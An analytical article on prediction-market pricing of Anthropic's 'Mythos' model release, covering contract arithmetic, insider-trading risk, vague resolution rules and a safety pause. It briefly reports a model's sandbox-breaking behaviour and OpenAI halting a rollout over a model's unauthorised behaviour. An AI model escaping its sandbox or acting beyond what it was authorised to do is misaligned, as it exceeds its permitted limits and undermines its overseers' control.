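The year-end contract on a public release of Mythos traded between 13 and 39 cents within an hour of the announcement, as some traders bought on the headline and others sold on the details. The last trade was for 38 contracts at 25 cents, worth $9.50. By the evening, the bid was 15 cents and the ask was 24. Three weeks earlier, the last trade had been at 17 cents, so the news may have moved the price very little.

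A public model called Mythos would have satisfied both sets of contracts, so dividing one price by the other gives a rough chance that the next public release would carry the Mythos name. For the November deadline, the contract on any Mythos-class model stood at 89 cents before the announcement, and the one on the Mythos name had last traded at 8 cents in August. That gives 8 ÷ 89, or about 9%. The true figure could easily be several points higher or lower because the two prices come from different days.

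Hari's own estimate for the year-end contract uses the same two steps. He puts the chance that Anthropic ships another Mythos-class model before January at 85%, and the chance that the public version has the Mythos name at one in four:

0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, or about 21%

This equals the midpoint of the 13 and 29 cents that Hari gives for larger orders. He offers little support for the one-in-four chance, and Anthropic had released two Mythos-numbered models by then without opening either to the public. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a short record, gives the same number. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so no successes in two attempts becomes one in four. The rule ignores what was known about Anthropic's reasons, which pointed to a lower figure. The company had written that making a model as capable as Mythos 5.1 generally available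 "comes with risks".

In the earlier formula, the 85% corresponds to whether the company acts and the 25% to whether its action fits the wording, so nearly all of the doubt was about the wording.

### What it costs to disagree

When Yes is quoted at 15 cents bid and 24 cents ask, anyone who puts its probability between about 13% and 25% has no reason to trade, a slightly wider range than the quoted prices. Buying No costs 85 cents, or 86 cents after fees by Hari's calculation, to win 14 cents in four months. With another cent for lost interest, that trade is worthwhile only if the chance of Yes is below about 13%. With a similar fee, buying Yes at 24 cents is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 25%.

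Trading was light. On the day of the announcement, 4,927 of the year-end contracts changed hands, worth roughly $1,000. The contract with a December deadline had last traded at 13 cents, but by the evening someone was offering 14 cents for it, so the last price was out of date. By comparison, a single Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock market listing had drawn $6 million by late October, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*.

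Polymarket's own contracts on the next Mythos-class model, *Next Mythos-Class Model released by…?*, had even less trading, with only $492 in total by 10 June. Prices that day gave a 45% chance of a release by 31 July, 63% by 31 August and 81% by 30 September, which implies a 50% chance by about 9 August. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, one day too late for the August contract.

Vague rules add to the cost of trading, because a trader can predict an event correctly and still lose money if the market settles the other way. Solflare's copy of Kalshi's rules names OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome, although OpenAI has nothing to do with Mythos. The meaning of "release" had already caused a much larger dispute. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that by December 2025 traders had bet more than $59 million on whether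 Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers, traders disagreed about whether this made it "live", and the question went to a blockchain vote.

Version 5.2 of Mythos raised a similar question for Kalshi. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws, without going through the company's vetting programme for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The more natural reading of Kalshi's rules is that this access doesn't count, because these customers get a security tool that runs on the model, and Anthropic still limits the model itself to vetted organisations. But the rules aren't explicit on this point, and a holder of Yes could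 argue that this is a model called Mythos on an expensive subscription, which the rules allow.

### Who knows the date

An employee of an AI company may know a release date weeks in advance. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The trades raised suspicions of insider trading but did not prove it. More companies have since made clear that their bans on trading with confidential information cover prediction markets.

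Traders can also bet accurately by searching patiently for clues. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses*, from August 2025, describes a Harvard student who searched the source files of Google's apps and its public code for signs of a new Gemini model. He had won $3,500 in about two months. On the blockchain, his trades would look much like those of a Google engineer with inside information.

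Kalshi bans trading by employees of the organisations that verify an outcome and by anyone with material non-public information. Read literally, the Mythos rules mistakenly apply the first ban to OpenAI's staff instead of Anthropic's. The second ban still covers Anthropic staff who have such information, but it is harder to enforce because Kalshi has to show what a trader knew.

The possibility of insiders matters even if none are trading, because it widens the gap between bid and ask. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of Yes is 20%, but one trader in ten already knows the answer and the other nine buy or sell at random. If the answer is Yes, 55% of orders will be purchases: the 10% from insiders and half of the other 90%. If the answer is No, 45% will be. After a purchase, the chance of Yes is therefore

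(0.20 × 0.55) ÷ (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.45) = 0.23

and after a sale it is 0.17 by the same method. Anyone who offers to trade with all comers must ask at least 23 cents and bid no more than 17 to avoid losing money on average. Fear of a few insiders could thus explain six cents of the nine-cent gap on Kalshi in September.

There is little sign of insider trading in the Mythos prices. Six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, Kalshi traders put the chance of a public Mythos release before July at only 21%. On 21 August, eleven days before the release of Fable 5.1, a Polymarket contract on the next Mythos-class model, expiring on 9 September, was priced at 45 cents, according to Orrery, which found no recent trades. An employee who knew the September date could have roughly doubled their money, but few contracts were for sale, so the profit would have been small.

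Regulators worry most about contracts whose outcome one person can control. In November 2026 Kalshi paused bets on which words President Trump would use in public, at the request of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CBS News, *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*). In July a White House teleprompter operator had made more than $100,000 on such bets. The commission said it objected because the bets depend on a person's conduct, which outsiders may be unable to verify. A contract on a safety declaration would face much the same objection, because a few executives decide whether to make the declaration, partly on evidence they keep private.

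### The pause of 30 November

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse are better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei also moved the start of training for the next model from November to January and said the company might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Amodei described the measures as proactive and not a response to an incident, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

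No price for the year-end Mythos contract has surfaced from after September, so the pause's effect on it is unknown. The price should have been low even before the pause. The Mythos-class release that Hari had given an 85% chance came on 9 November, but Mythos itself stayed restricted. For the contract to resolve Yes after that, Anthropic had to either release another Mythos-class model by the end of December or open an existing Mythos model to everyone. Its first three public Mythos-class releases came 84 and 69 days apart, which suggested late January for a fourth, and the pause made a December release even less likely. Opening Mythos 5.2 to the public would also have made little sense, since Anthropic had just said its misuse controls needed work. A price of a few cents would be reasonable, mostly reflecting doubt about how the contract's wording applies to cases such as Claude Security.

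A contract on the release of a new public model by March 2027 would have been a better test of the pause, because the January date falls within the period it covers. Its price would have dropped sharply if traders had believed Amodei.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. The jump is weak evidence of how long the pause will last, because a share price also depends on revenue, regulation and the company's reputation. Investors may have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, or hoped that a more cautious company would face fewer lawsuits and government orders.

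### What a release price reveals about safeguards

The price of a contract on a model's release gives some information about safeguards, because a company will hold back a model it cannot make safe enough. The clearest evidence is the 89-cent price of a contract on the release of another Mythos-class model by November. Traders were confident that Anthropic would keep trusting its filters enough to give the public a model it considered dangerous without them, and they were right, at least until the pause.

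The price does not show whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a company that has the stronger safeguards ready can release such a model at once. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help novices with known weapons, and it released Fable 5.1, the same model with safeguards, on the same day. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical for cybersecurity. A trader who expected a model to cross a threshold soon therefore had no clear reason to bet against its release.

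A delay is just as hard to interpret. In June the government took Fable 5 offline after Anthropic had decided it was safe to release. In late September, according to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers worried about unauthorised behaviour by the model, which is a different problem from misuse by users. In November Anthropic blamed its misuse controls for a delay. A contract on a release date would have lost value in all three cases, and nobody could have told from the price alone which problem had caused the delay.

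Safeguards can also change a great deal without affecting any of these contracts. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it reported about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, and said that the protection was as strong as before. Whether the protection is as strong matters more for public safety than the model's name, but Kalshi's contracts covered the name and not the filters.
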